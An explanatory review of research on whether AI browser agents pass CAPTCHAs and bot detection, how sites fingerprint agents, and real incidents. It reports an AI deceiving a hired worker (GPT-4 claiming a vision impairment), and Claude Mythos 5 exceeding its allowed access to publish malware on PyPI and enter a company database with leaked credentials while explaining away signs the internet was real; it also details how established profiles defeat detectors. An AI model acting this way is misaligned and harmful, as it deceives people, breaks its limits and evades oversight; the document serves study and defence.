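The researchers began with six agents in their default form. Browser-Use, Skyvern and Manus ran on their makers' cloud servers. BrowserOS and Perplexity's Comet are browsers with a built-in AI model. Nanobrowser is an extension that runs in the user's own copy of Chrome. The researchers gave each agent a name and password and told it to log in and attempt any challenge it met. Each agent had 20 attempts at each page, and an attempt counted as a success only if the agent passed the check and submitted the form. The researchers checked the final page themselves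 instead of relying on the agent's report.

Comet scored zero because it declined to fill in or submit the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. The score doesn't show whether it could have passed. A safety policy like this protects a site only from people who choose that agent.

Manus tried all seven pages and failed on each. The cloud versions of Browser-Use and Skyvern could get past hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v2. Both agents include CAPTCHA-solving software, according to their makers. But no agent could solve certain hCaptcha puzzles, including one about routing a pipe.

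Only Nanobrowser consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle. It also passed the invisible form of reCAPTCHA v2 in every trial, without having to solve an image grid. Turnstile was less strict, admitting both Nanobrowser and the cloud version of Browser-Use. Skyvern passed Turnstile's tick-box version in almost every run by ticking the box.

Nanobrowser ran in a real Chrome browser signed in to a Google account. That might explain its success, but it also differed from the other agents in its software and how it controlled the page. A cloud agent comes with a fixed browser, so this test couldn't separate the effect of the agent from the effect of its browser setup.

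### The same agent in four browsers

For the second experiment, the researchers chose four agents that they could run on their own machines: Browser-Use, Skyvern, OpenManus and SeeAct. They left each agent unchanged and gave it four browsers in turn:

- an automation browser, which came with the agent and had no history
- ordinary Chrome in a private window, with no account
- ordinary Chrome with a new profile, signed in to a newly created Google account
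- ordinary Chrome with an established profile, signed in to a long-used Google account and holding the cookies, stored data and history of ordinary use

Each combination of agent, browser and check had 20 trials, of which either none or at least 18 succeeded. In the successful combinations, the few failures occurred because the agent didn't finish the login, not because the check blocked it. The table shows which browsers each agent could pass with.

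| Agent | reCAPTCHA v3 | Invisible reCAPTCHA v2 | Invisible Turnstile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use | Established profile only | Established profile only | All four |
| Skyvern | Established profile only | Established profile only | All but the automation browser |
| SeeAct | Established profile only | None | All but the automation browser |
| OpenManus | Established profile only | None | None |

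reCAPTCHA v3 gave every agent a score of 0.1 in each of the first three browsers. With the established profile, successful runs scored between 0.7 and 1.0. The usual threshold of 0.5 falls in the middle of that gap, so a site could have moved it a long way in either direction without changing a single verdict. Switching from an automation browser to real Chrome made no difference to the score, and neither did signing in to a new Google account.

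Invisible reCAPTCHA v2 also rejected everything before the last step, and then admitted only two of the four agents. The paper's results table and the discussion beside it show that OpenManus and SeeAct failed even with the established profile, but according to a later passage, version 2 admitted all four agents. If the table is right, version 2 required something in addition to the established profile.

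The Google account made no difference to Turnstile's results. Skyvern and SeeAct needed only an ordinary copy of Chrome to pass, even in a private window, which is consistent with Cloudflare's promise that Turnstile would not look for cookies. But Browser-Use passed in every browser and OpenManus in none, so Turnstile must have been reacting to some difference between the agents.

Ousat and colleagues think the difference comes from how the agents type and click. A person using a page generates a stream of small events as keys go down and up and the pointer moves. Browser-Use also generates a full stream of these events. OpenManus fills in a whole field at once and can click without moving the pointer. SeeAct also fills in whole fields at once but passed, so Turnstile probably relied more on the clicks than the typing. The evidence for this is thin, since only one agent failed throughout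 and the four differ in other ways.

### History or human-like behaviour?

In the reCAPTCHA v3 tests, human-like input was neither necessary nor sufficient to pass. Browser-Use imitated a person's input most fully but scored 0.1 without the established profile. OpenManus passed with the profile, though it hardly imitated a person at all.

In *Guilty until proven human*, Agrawal describes a similar result with Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI. Although Operator pasted its text and moved the mouse in straight lines, reCAPTCHA v3 rated it as human with high confidence. Agrawal concludes that detectors of this kind measure browser fingerprints, the reputation of network addresses and cookie history, however their makers describe them. He co-founded Roundtable, which sells a rival system based on behaviour, but an experiment by Ousat and colleagues, who sell no such product, also supports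 his conclusion.

Chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. If a check admitted an agent one time in seven, it would reject all 20 attempts less than 5% of the time, and the experiment contains dozens of combinations with no successes. A greater weakness is that the paper describes only one established profile, so 20 trials with it mostly repeat the same measurement of how Google rates that profile. Another account of the same age might have scored lower.

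The last step also combined two changes, an older account and a browser with more cookies and history. The researchers treat them as one property and don't attribute the result to either one, so it is unclear how reCAPTCHA v3 would score an old account on a new computer or a well-used browser with nobody signed in. Both situations are common among ordinary people.

The paper reports no trial with people, which would have helped to show what the score measures. If a person typing by hand in the new profile also got 0.1, that would suggest the reCAPTCHA v3 score depended almost entirely on history. A score of 0.7 would mean that behaviour also counts, but that a good history outweighs it.

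The researchers tested only login pages they owned, and reCAPTCHA v3 may score the same visitor differently on a busy shop or bank site. Every run used Google's own browser, Chrome, on a desktop computer, signed in to a Google account. Ousat and colleagues don't extend the results to Firefox, Safari or phones, and they warn that Google's scoring can change over time.

The experiment does establish that a sufficiently trusted profile can make reCAPTCHA v3 overlook crude automation. How many profiles have that effect is unknown.

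### The argument that trust can be transferred

Ousat and colleagues use these results to make a general argument. An invisible check is meant to let ordinary people through without effort, so it has to trust something they already have, and an attacker can acquire the same thing. Trusting only something rare would stop attackers but also turn away many of the people the check was meant to spare.

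Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because an agent with the established profile scores as well as a real user. The profile can also be reused, unlike a solved puzzle, which admits one visitor once. The same profile worked for different agents and on more than one protected page, without being adjusted for each. The researchers therefore regard creating the profile as a one-time effort that an attacker can spread over many attempts.

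The argument is convincing for a single account but weaker for thousands. An ordinary person needs one Google account and logs in to a handful of sites a day. An attacker who wants to test 100,000 stolen passwords needs either many accounts or one that Google keeps trusting through 100,000 logins. Google can withhold trust until an account has aged, limit how many checks it passes in a day, and revoke trust when its activity looks suspicious. Google can detect such activity because so many websites use its service.

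The experiment offers some support for this reply. The newly created account was useless, even though the researchers had given it a little history. In 2016, by contrast, a program could create tens of thousands of cookies a day that satisfied reCAPTCHA's background check. An account's age is harder to fake than a cookie, and an attacker who has spent months ageing an account loses that work when Google revokes it.

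Yet attackers can prepare accounts in advance or steal established ones from real people. Any limit on use must be high enough for the busiest honest users, and a wrongful revocation could cut someone off from their email. Ousat and colleagues didn't test how Google responds to heavy use of one account, so their results can't show whether Google or the attackers would prevail. They propose tying trust to a particular device so that an attacker can't transfer it to another.

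None of these limits would affect a personal assistant that works in its user's own browser, because the browser already has an established profile and a few bookings a day look like normal use. If reCAPTCHA v3 generally works as it did in this study, it will block an anonymous agent on a rented server but admit the same agent in its owner's browser.

### The cost of each further attempt

To measure what reCAPTCHA v3 still cost an attacker, the researchers kept the established profile and tested four language models in both Skyvern and Browser-Use, with 100 attempts for each pairing. They left out Turnstile because it had been so easy to pass that they saw little cost left to measure.

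The agents completed 710 of the 800 logins, and every completed login scored between 0.9 and 1.0. In the other 90, the agent failed to submit the form. Whether an agent finished depended on both the model's ability and the software around it. The open model gpt-oss-120b completed 98% of logins in Browser-Use but 55% in Skyvern, while GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, completed 98% and 99%, respectively. A site that relies on reCAPTCHA v3 therefore can't expect the limits of weaker models to protect it.

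The paper compares using an established profile with two other ways past reCAPTCHA v3: solving services, which charge for every token, and programs that learn to imitate human mouse movements convincingly, which need a long and expensive training run. An agent with an established profile completed up to 99% of its logins without either expense. Ousat and colleagues found that the defence itself added no measurable cost per attempt.

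That finding leaves out the price of the profile, because the researchers already had one. It also leaves out how long a profile lasts. If an account costs A dollars and supports n logins before Google stops trusting it, the cost per login is

A / n

Suppose an established account costs $5. If Google revoked it after 100 logins, each login would cost five cents, or $50 per 1,000. If it lasted for 100,000 logins, the cost would fall to five cents per 1,000. The study showed that one profile could support at least 710 logins, or about $7 per 1,000 at this invented price. Getting 1,000 successes with 2Captcha's tokens would cost about the same, including the tokens that score too low. The claim that the defence adds almost no cost therefore depends on an account supporting many more logins than the 710 in the study.

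Running the agent costs money too. The average login took 56 to 206 seconds and used 6,390 to 77,416 tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. At an illustrative price of 20 cents per million tokens, 1,000 attempts would cost $1.28 to $15.48. The researchers count this as the cost of the task, which is reasonable for comparing defences, but an attacker would pay for every attempt, even if 999 in 1,000 passwords failed.

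### What vendors found when they tested themselves

Companies that sell bot detection have run wider comparisons, usually including their own product. In 2025, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five systems on tasks such as signing up, answering a survey and writing a review. The visitors were split equally among simple scripts, tools that take over a person's real browser, and AI agents. Each system classified 150 sessions.

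Roundtable's own product, Proof of Human, caught 87% of the bots, while reCAPTCHA v3 caught 69% and Turnstile 33%, according to Biometric Update's *roundtable launches system to detect bots using behavioral biometrics*. Simple scripts accounted for 50 of the 150 sessions, which is also 33%. Turnstile may therefore have caught all the scripts and nothing else, but Roundtable reports only overall rates.

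Roundtable explains the ranking by whether each system analyses how visitors behave. reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha and Roundtable's own product do, while the other two, Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro, rely mainly on the device and network. The experiment by Ousat and colleagues casts doubt on that explanation. In their tests, reCAPTCHA v3's results depended on the profile, and Turnstile was the system that distinguished between ways of clicking. Roundtable compared finished products without varying one property at a time, so its figures can't show why one caught more bots than another.

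In October 2026, Proof of Human published a newer benchmark of five products, again including its own. Turnstile flagged none of the sessions by three AI agents, and hCaptcha flagged between 0% and 16%, depending on the agent. reCAPTCHA v3 flagged between 72% and 100% but missed a disguised script entirely.

The high figures for reCAPTCHA v3 are surprising because Roundtable's earlier *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* stated that it fails to detect agents in real browsers. ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's successor to Operator, also passed it in the 2025 benchmark. Google may have improved its detection since then. The difference could also come from the browsers, because in the experiment by Ousat and colleagues, changing only the browser profile took an agent from certain rejection to near-certain admission. A detection rate for AI agents means little to a site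 unless the tested agents' browsers resemble those its visitors will use.

reCAPTCHA v3's failure to detect the script is consistent with this. A program doesn't need a language model to use an acceptable browser, so a check that mostly examines the browser may admit a simple bot while stopping a sophisticated one.

Turnstile doesn't let every agent through either. OpenManus failed it in all four browsers, and Fayolle and colleagues found that Turnstile left ChatGPT Agent waiting indefinitely, probably because of the agent's HTTP headers. hCaptcha's result was much better in 2025, but at the time Roundtable counted an agent as caught if it didn't solve a puzzle hCaptcha showed it. Many agents refused to attempt the puzzles, and Roundtable acknowledges that most could easily have solved them.

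The 2025 benchmark didn't measure how often each system mistakes a person for a bot, a more basic gap that Roundtable also acknowledges. A system that flagged every visitor would have come first with 100%. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, raises the same objection to a test by another vendor, Resemble AI. Resemble AI's own detector caught at least 98.8% of disguised agents, while six rival tools caught 3.1% to 14.8%. The company didn't report the number of sessions or how often the detectors mistook people for bots, so a site owner couldn't work out how many customers the better detector would turn away.

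## Can a site recognise an AI agent that gets through?

An agent that passes a check may still leave enough traces for the site to recognise it as software, so a high pass rate doesn't mean that an agent's traffic looks like a person's. Google and Cloudflare judge visitors quickly, from the signals they choose to collect, and try not to turn away a site's customers. Researchers who record everything a visitor sends can look for differences between agents and people that the two companies miss or ignore.

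### Nine defended sites

In early 2026, Fayolle and colleagues measured how often agents got through and how easy they were to recognise. They built nine test sites, seven with one kind of defence each and two with several combined. The defences included reCAPTCHA v3, Turnstile, Anubis and the open-source CAPTCHA Prosopo. The researchers sent twelve tools to these sites and to an undefended one. The tools were three simple scrapers, three browser automation frameworks and six AI agents. They collected 1,383 usable visits.

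Two agents got past all nine sites' defences in at least one configuration. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own machine, did so with both of the Claude models it used. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, did so with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Claude Opus 4.5, it found the right place on Prosopo's CAPTCHA but failed to click it. The extension also refused to attempt Prosopo on 20 visits, which the researchers counted as blocks.

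They then trained a classifier to name the tool behind each visit, with people as one of the possible answers. It did best when it combined all the fingerprints:

| Evidence | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| TLS fingerprint | 45.4% |
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Address and TLS fingerprint | 80.6% |
| Browser fingerprint, including HTTP headers | 93.1% |
| Everything combined | 99.3% |

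Agents that ran in their makers' clouds were the easiest to recognise, because each maker's machines tend to be alike. ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and the same unusual screen size, and its TLS fingerprint alone identified it every time. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome had the same TLS fingerprints as a person using Chrome on the same machine, so the classifier needed their browser fingerprints to tell them apart.

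The study included only 40 human visits, all made by the researchers from two Linux machines. Those visits were 3% of the classifier's data, so a classifier that mistook every person for a bot could still have been 97% accurate. The results were near perfect for each group separately, including people, but each round of testing contained only about eight human visits.

### Disguises that stand out

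Some agents offer a stealth mode meant to hide signs of automation. Crawl4AI, a crawler that uses a language model, passed reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile in its ordinary mode but failed both in stealth mode. Stealth mode did help against Cloudflare's free bot blocking, which had stopped the crawler in ordinary mode.

Crawl4AI's stealth mode created contradictions. For example, it appeared to arrive from websites it had never visited, and one of its browser permissions had a value that no standard browser reports. Such combinations are rare among real visitors.

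The stealth mode of Browser-Use's cloud service failed for a different reason. Fayolle and colleagues found no notable difference between its browser fingerprints in the two modes, but its network addresses differed. In ordinary mode, nearly all the addresses belonged to home internet connections. In stealth mode, 98% belonged to data centres, and a reputation service listed 98% as abusive. They couldn't tell whether the company did this deliberately or by mistake.

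### Why the reCAPTCHA v3 results disagree

In the experiment by Ousat and colleagues, reCAPTCHA v3 gave every agent a score of 0.1 unless the agent used an established profile. Fayolle and colleagues found it much more lenient, admitting several agents without such a profile and even ordinary automation frameworks that involve no AI. In Proof of Human's October benchmark, reCAPTCHA v3 flagged most of the agents' sessions.

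The results from the nine-site study help to show which differences matter:

| Tool | Network address | reCAPTCHA v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer | University | Passed |
| OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome | University | Passed |
| Browser-Use, run locally | University | Passed |
| Crawl4AI, ordinary mode | University | Passed |
| Crawl4AI, either of two disguises | University | Blocked |
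| Browser-Use cloud, ordinary mode | Mostly home connections | Passed |
| Browser-Use cloud, stealth mode | Data centres with a bad reputation | Blocked |
| ChatGPT Agent | Mostly data centres | Passed |
| Skyvern cloud | Mostly home connections | Blocked |

Different thresholds probably don't explain the disagreement. Ousat and colleagues required a score above 0.5. Fayolle and colleagues used the default settings and recorded whether each tool passed, not its score. But almost any sensible threshold would reject a score of 0.1, so the tools that passed in their study probably scored higher.

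**Network addresses** are a more likely cause. In the nine-site study, Cloudflare's free bot blocking admitted even the simplest scrapers, which the researchers attribute to the good reputation of their university's addresses. That reputation may also have raised reCAPTCHA scores. With little else changed, Browser-Use's cloud service passed from home addresses and failed from data centres with a bad reputation. But the address can't be the whole explanation, because Skyvern failed from home addresses and ChatGPT Agent passed from data centres. Only 14% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses were on the abuse list, so reputation may matter more than whether an address belongs to a data centre.

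**The browser** mattered too. Crawl4AI went from passing to failing on the same machines when it turned on a disguise.

**Accounts and history** decided the outcome in the study by Ousat and colleagues, but they can't always be necessary, because Browser-Use and Crawl4AI normally start each session with an empty browser and both passed in the nine-site study. An established profile may therefore make up for weaknesses elsewhere, but a visitor with a good IP address and a consistent browser may not need one.

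Ousat and colleagues had also kept their pages online for more than eight months, whereas the other team had been recording traffic for only about three weeks when its tests began. Google may judge visitors to a new site differently. The nine-site study made only about five visits for each combination of agent, model and site, compared with 20 in the other experiment. Neither study varied address, browser, account and site age separately, so it remains uncertain how much each one matters relative to the others.

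### Recognising agents by how they type and click

A site can also track what a visitor does after the page loads. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded seven agents as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Each agent completed 1,000 runs, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers.

Every agent's pointer jumped straight to the target at the moment of the click, instead of moving across the page as a person's does. Several agents pasted their text or filled in whole fields at once. Those that pressed keys did so much faster than the students, with Browser-Use averaging about five milliseconds between keys. The students typed less evenly and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

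The researchers measured their classifier by F1, a score that is 1 when perfect and falls when the classifier misses members of a group or wrongly includes outsiders. The classifier scored 0.9994 using behaviour alone and 0.82 using browser fingerprints alone. Three of the agents had identical browser fingerprints when run on the same Mac.

Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably recognised the agent because Manus identifies itself. The comparison favours the researchers' classifier, because they trained and tested it on the same seven agents.

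Behaviour also depends on the task. When the classifier was trained on two tasks and tested on the third, its F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser fingerprints raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the locally run agents all used the researchers' few test machines, while the students used their own, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the machines. Wang and colleagues also warn that people and agents may share browser fingerprints in practice.

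*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents with 30 people and three traditional crawlers. Each agent and crawler made 30 visits. The test pages included a button that appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel, and a quiz whose hidden labels contradicted the visible answers. The study's classifier, using only behaviour, correctly identified every complete session by an agent or a person.

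The classifier behind that perfect score may have recognised some agents partly because they hadn't finished the task. Four of the six agents skipped the last test page in all 30 runs, and the classifier's data included which pages each visitor had opened. Everyone in the human group also used the same laptop, owned by the researchers, so the TLS fingerprints and headers for "people" describe a single machine. When Kang and colleagues removed the signals most likely to reveal the source machine, the combined score stayed perfect because behaviour alone was enough.

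Behavioural evidence takes time to collect. In Wang and colleagues' study, accuracy levelled off after about three minutes with behaviour alone, or one minute with browser fingerprints added. Kang and colleagues reached an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests to the server. A shop can observe a customer for several minutes before payment, but a scraper that copies one page and leaves gives a site little behaviour to judge.

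### Same answers, different working

Developers could change how an agent clicks and types without changing its model. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), Rmus, Hardy and colleagues looked for differences in how people and models work through a problem. They gave 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and to agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model completed the set 50 times. The tasks included recalling a list of digits and judging whether a rotated shape was a mirror image.

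The agents' results were statistically indistinguishable from people's on 13 of the 30 tasks. The researchers tested whether agents could still be recognised by how they worked, using AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen agent as more machine-like than a randomly chosen person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On those 13 tasks, the AUC was 0.55 based on the final results and 0.88 based on measures of how the visitor had worked. On CAPTCHA image grids, for example, people and agents were about equally successful but clicked the squares in different patterns.

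An AUC of 0.88 means that if the classifier compared a random person with a random AI agent, it would rate the person as more machine-like about one time in eight. The result of one such task would be a poor reason to block anyone, although a site could combine several tasks or add the result to other evidence. Three of the four authors work at Proof of Human, which sells behavioural detection.

### When the agent adapts

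Most agents in these studies made no special effort to behave like people. Wang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues both discuss agents that would, but neither team tested one. Wang and colleagues came closest when they told their agents to type a forum post instead of pasting it. Only Claude for Chrome changed its method, and it left less than a millisecond between keys, which is too fast for a person.

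Rmus and colleagues tested deliberate imitation on three tasks that they could present as text. Their classifier mistook at most 20% of runs by the three unmodified commercial models for human. The researchers then trained open models to copy people's individual choices, and these models passed as human in 42% of runs on average. Models also trained to match the measures used by the classifier passed in 66%, and the largest passed in 90.5%.

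The imitation didn't carry over well to new measures or tasks. When the classifier used measures not used in training, the second group's average fell from 66% to 39%. On a different task it fell to 20%, about the same as for the unmodified models. A fixed, published test of behaviour would therefore be easy to train against, but a site that kept changing its tasks could make attackers start again each time, and they would need recordings of people doing each new task.

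Sites can also retrain their detectors. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a site that already knows its visitor is an agent can identify which of 14 language models is running it. Each model worked through 1,050 questions and shopping tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, using the same agent software. The best classifier's average F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The paper's headline figure of 96% is for the model that was easiest to recognise.

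The timing of an agent's actions was the strongest clue, so the researchers added random pauses. The classifier's accuracy fell sharply, but retraining it on agents that paused recovered most of the loss. The retrained classifier relied more on where the agents clicked and which keys they used. Giving every model the same browsing procedure had a similar effect. On one set of shopping tasks, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining.

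These tests measure how well a site can tell one model from another, so they don't show whether random pauses would make an agent look human. Retraining also requires examples of the new behaviour. A site can collect them by running a public agent itself, but not if the attacker's software is private. Lugoloobi and colleagues present their method mainly as a danger to people who use agents, because a malicious site could recognise the model and show it instructions designed to exploit its weaknesses.

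### An agent in its user's own browser

An agent is hardest to recognise when it runs in its user's own browser, because it then has the user's network address, TLS fingerprint and cookies, and most or all of the same browser fingerprint. Ousat and colleagues showed that reCAPTCHA v3 can give such an agent the trust its user has earned.

The evidence on whether a browser fingerprint can still reveal an agent is mixed. Fayolle and colleagues ran people and local agents on the same two machines and could tell them apart. But differences in window size or permissions might have come from how the researchers set up each tool, and might not appear on another user's computer. Wang and colleagues found no overlap between people and agents, but the people in their study, who were students, never used the agents' machines, so the differences could have come from the machines.

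That leaves behaviour, which may mix a person's actions with an agent's. A user might sign in by hand, let the agent fill a shopping basket and take over again to pay. The studies of browsing behaviour compared sessions controlled entirely by a person with sessions controlled entirely by an agent. A classifier applied to a mixed session as a whole might miss the agent, while one applied to each action separately would have less evidence for each classification.

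Password managers and keyboard navigation can also make people look like agents. A site that rejected everyone who used them would turn away some of its customers, possibly including people who can't use a mouse.

### From test sites to live traffic

Near-perfect accuracy in these studies usually means that a classifier chose correctly from a short list of tools included in its training data. A live site also gets visits from tools that weren't in that data. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving one model at a time out of the training data. For most models, the AUC for detecting the unfamiliar model was above 0.6, better than guessing but too weak to rely on. Detection of Seed-2.0-Lite was worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks, even though it was the easiest model to identify when it was included in training.

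Smaller changes also made the classifier less accurate. When it was trained on one set of tasks and tested on another on the same website, its average F1 was between 0.41 and 0.56. When the same models ran in different agent software, it did little better than guessing. Training on examples from both kinds of software restored the score to between 0.74 and 0.81, but a site would have to collect such examples for every agent it wanted to recognise.

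Agents also change between versions. In the study by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent pasted its text and Skyvern typed the last 20 characters of a long entry key by key. Kang and colleagues tested newer systems from the same makers and found that OpenAI's agent typed each character, while Skyvern pressed no keys. A classifier trained on the earlier behaviour might not have recognised either newer system.

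These studies included too few people to show how often a classifier would stop a real customer. A classifier that wrongly flagged one person in 20 would still have about a one in five chance of getting all 30 people in Kang and colleagues' study right. On a site where agents are rare, a classifier with that error rate would stop more people than agents. Results from students and volunteers on a borrowed laptop also can't show how a classifier would treat older customers or people who use assistive software.

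## What happened when autonomous agents met CAPTCHAs on the live internet?

On a test site, researchers choose the defence, and it protects nothing of value. A few agents have also met CAPTCHAs on real websites, usually while doing some other task. Their developers, testers and users have published enough to compare how the checks affected the agents and what happened afterwards.

| Agent | Task | Barrier | Time spent on it | Outcome |
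|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (disclosed March 2023) | Get a CAPTCHA solved | CAPTCHA | No figure | A hired worker solved it |
| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | Convert a video | Cloudflare tick-box | One click | Admitted |
| Claude Mythos 5 (disclosed July 2026) | Publish a package on PyPI | CAPTCHAs, email address, phone number | Most of a run lasting at least 10 hours | Got in; PyPI removed the package about an hour later |
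| Claude Mythos 5 (July 2026) | Get code accepted on GitHub | Sign-up checks | No figure | Got in; a person refused the code |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Register with six network services | Four CAPTCHAs | No figure | Passed all four; its attack failed for another reason |

### A hired worker and a tick-box

OpenAI described the best-known case in the documentation it released with GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment and found the images hard to see, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

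GPT-4 came up with the lie, but the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that ran the test, arranged much of the rest. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for GPT-4, which had no browser of its own. The case is therefore poor evidence of what an agent could do unaided, though people often retell it as the story of a machine that hired and deceived a human on its own initiative. It does show that a model could exploit the oldest weakness of CAPTCHAs, which is that somebody else can solve them.

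By July 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had its own browser. A user asked it to convert a video and posted screenshots of it ticking Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" box while explaining that it had to prove it wasn't a bot. The site let it in without a puzzle. The click proves little, and Cloudflare's Turnstile didn't admit the same agent in later tests by Fayolle and colleagues.

### What Mythos 5 needed before it could publish

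The fullest record of an agent struggling with CAPTCHAs comes from a security test that went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude Mythos 5, a model offered only to invited organisations, put malware on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden data. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration.

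Inside the exercise, the model found a document that told the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's simulated computers to install it. Publishing required a PyPI account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. The model tried and failed to find a free number or get money for one. Eventually it found a free email provider whose addresses PyPI accepted, opened the account and uploaded the package.

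Anthropic published a longer analysis on 9 September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), with a timeline of the run's 1,881 actions. The model reached the real internet at about action 30 and had settled on its plan by action 69. It tried email providers from action 85 to 300, then spent until action 560 looking for a phone number and, briefly, for money. The package went online at around action 1,400.

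The model therefore took about 1,330 actions, or 71% of the run, to get from the decision to the upload. Anthropic gives only a range for the length of the runs it analyzed, about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the model's actions were evenly spread over the run, it spent between 7 and 24 hours on something a person with a phone and an email address could do in minutes.

PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 outside computers had installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to look for malware. One company's scanner leaked its login credentials to the model, which used them to get into the company's live database. The run timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

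### Hundreds of pages on CAPTCHAs

Anthropic didn't mention CAPTCHAs in its July disclosure, and in its September summary of the run it attributed the delay to email accounts and phone numbers. Journalists found the CAPTCHAs in the 1,022-page transcript, which Anthropic released so that others could study it.

According to the Ukrainian news report *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (InternetUA, 2026), the model spent hundreds of those pages on checks from hCaptcha and Fastly, a company that carries and protects web traffic much as Cloudflare does. It read Fastly's distorted text correctly but had far more trouble with hCaptcha's picture puzzles, in which it had to pick the animal that didn't belong. It compared nearly identical crocodiles and frogs at length, and searched for the outline of a cat among gorillas.

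Mythos 5 learned to solve these puzzles, but at first it was too slow. It often reasoned for more than two minutes, by which time its token had expired and the server rejected it. GPT-5 had failed many puzzles the same way in Roundtable's test. Mythos 5 got through after it began to answer faster.

*Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes a Gizmodo article that gives more details. The model kept returning to the same images and doubting its answers. It also suspected that the test might be "broken by design", and at one point it did not notice that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window, so some of the lost time was unrelated to recognising animals.

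Anthropic's timeline has no highlights between actions 560 and 1,395, a gap of 835 actions, or 44% of the run. Much of the struggle with hCaptcha may fall in that gap, but the timeline doesn't show how many actions involved CAPTCHAs. The number of pages is a poor substitute because it measures how much the model wrote, and one model can write pages about a puzzle that another would answer, correctly or not, in a line.

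### Did the barrier hold?

In most headlines, the CAPTCHA beat the agent. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, repeated TechCrunch's conclusion that the test had stumped the bot. Nacinovich (2026), in *Anthropic reveló la falla de sus agentes de IA rebeldes*, told Argentine readers that CAPTCHAs had defeated Anthropic's rebel agents, and that Mythos 5 wrote its attack code without difficulty but got stuck for hours on ordinary puzzles. InternetUA reported both outcomes. Its headline says the model broke the CAPTCHA, its opening paragraph says an ordinary anti-bot system stopped the model, and a later passage says the model registered and published its malware.

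The CAPTCHA on PyPI's sign-up page failed to keep malware out. The model opened an account, published three versions of its package and got into a real company's database.

The delay still matters, because CAPTCHAs are mainly a defence against volume. At 7 to 24 hours per account, one agent working around the clock would open one to three accounts a day. A spammer who depends on new accounts would have little use for an agent this slow. But an attacker who publishes a malicious package needs only one account, because the package can infect every computer that installs it, and a day's wait would hardly deter them.

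Even for a spammer, the delay might not last. Mythos 5 spent part of its time learning how the sign-up worked, so a second account would probably have taken less time. An operator could also run many agents at once.

The model's lack of money probably explains part of the delay. A criminal running the same agent could have given it a few dollars, more than enough for a CAPTCHA-solving service and a phone number. The hours Mythos 5 lost therefore measure how much these checks delay an agent that has no money.

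The phone number was the only requirement the model never met. It still got into PyPI because at least one email provider didn't require a number and PyPI accepted that provider's addresses. PyPI was in effect relying on the checks of every email provider it hadn't blocked, so this protection was only as strong as the least demanding provider's checks.

Long delays also discourage people more than they discourage software. A person who had failed a dozen animal puzzles might well give up on the account. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tended to continue what it was already doing. When researchers replayed parts of the run and reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it took three more turns in between. An agent like this is likely to keep trying until it succeeds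 or its operator runs out of time or money.

Schneier compared the transcript with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", Neal Agarwal's browser game of CAPTCHA-like puzzles. He concluded that it was hard to know what to believe. The two accounts don't conflict, because they involve different models and different tests. The game can't show whether a real site would have trusted the agent's browser or let its token expire. It is also an imperfect test of being human, since one of Schneier's readers, who has worked in biology for years, couldn't get past the vegetable puzzle on level 4.

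### A warning that the model explained away

The bot protection also gave the model evidence that it was on the real internet. At action 81 it noted that the protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it reasoned that uploading malware to the real PyPI would be a genuine attack and unacceptable, but then convinced itself that the whole internet around it was simulated.

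Anthropic later replayed the run up to that point and asked the model why it was continuing when it acknowledged some chance that the site was real. The model answered that it was only registering a throwaway account and would stop if it met identity verification that looked genuine. In the original run, it had continued past the CAPTCHAs and the requests for a phone number.

In another set of replays, researchers got better results by adding a line to the model's input saying that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet. After reading that, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Subtler evidence, such as genuine security certificates, made the model more likely to acknowledge that the site might be real but didn't significantly change what it did.

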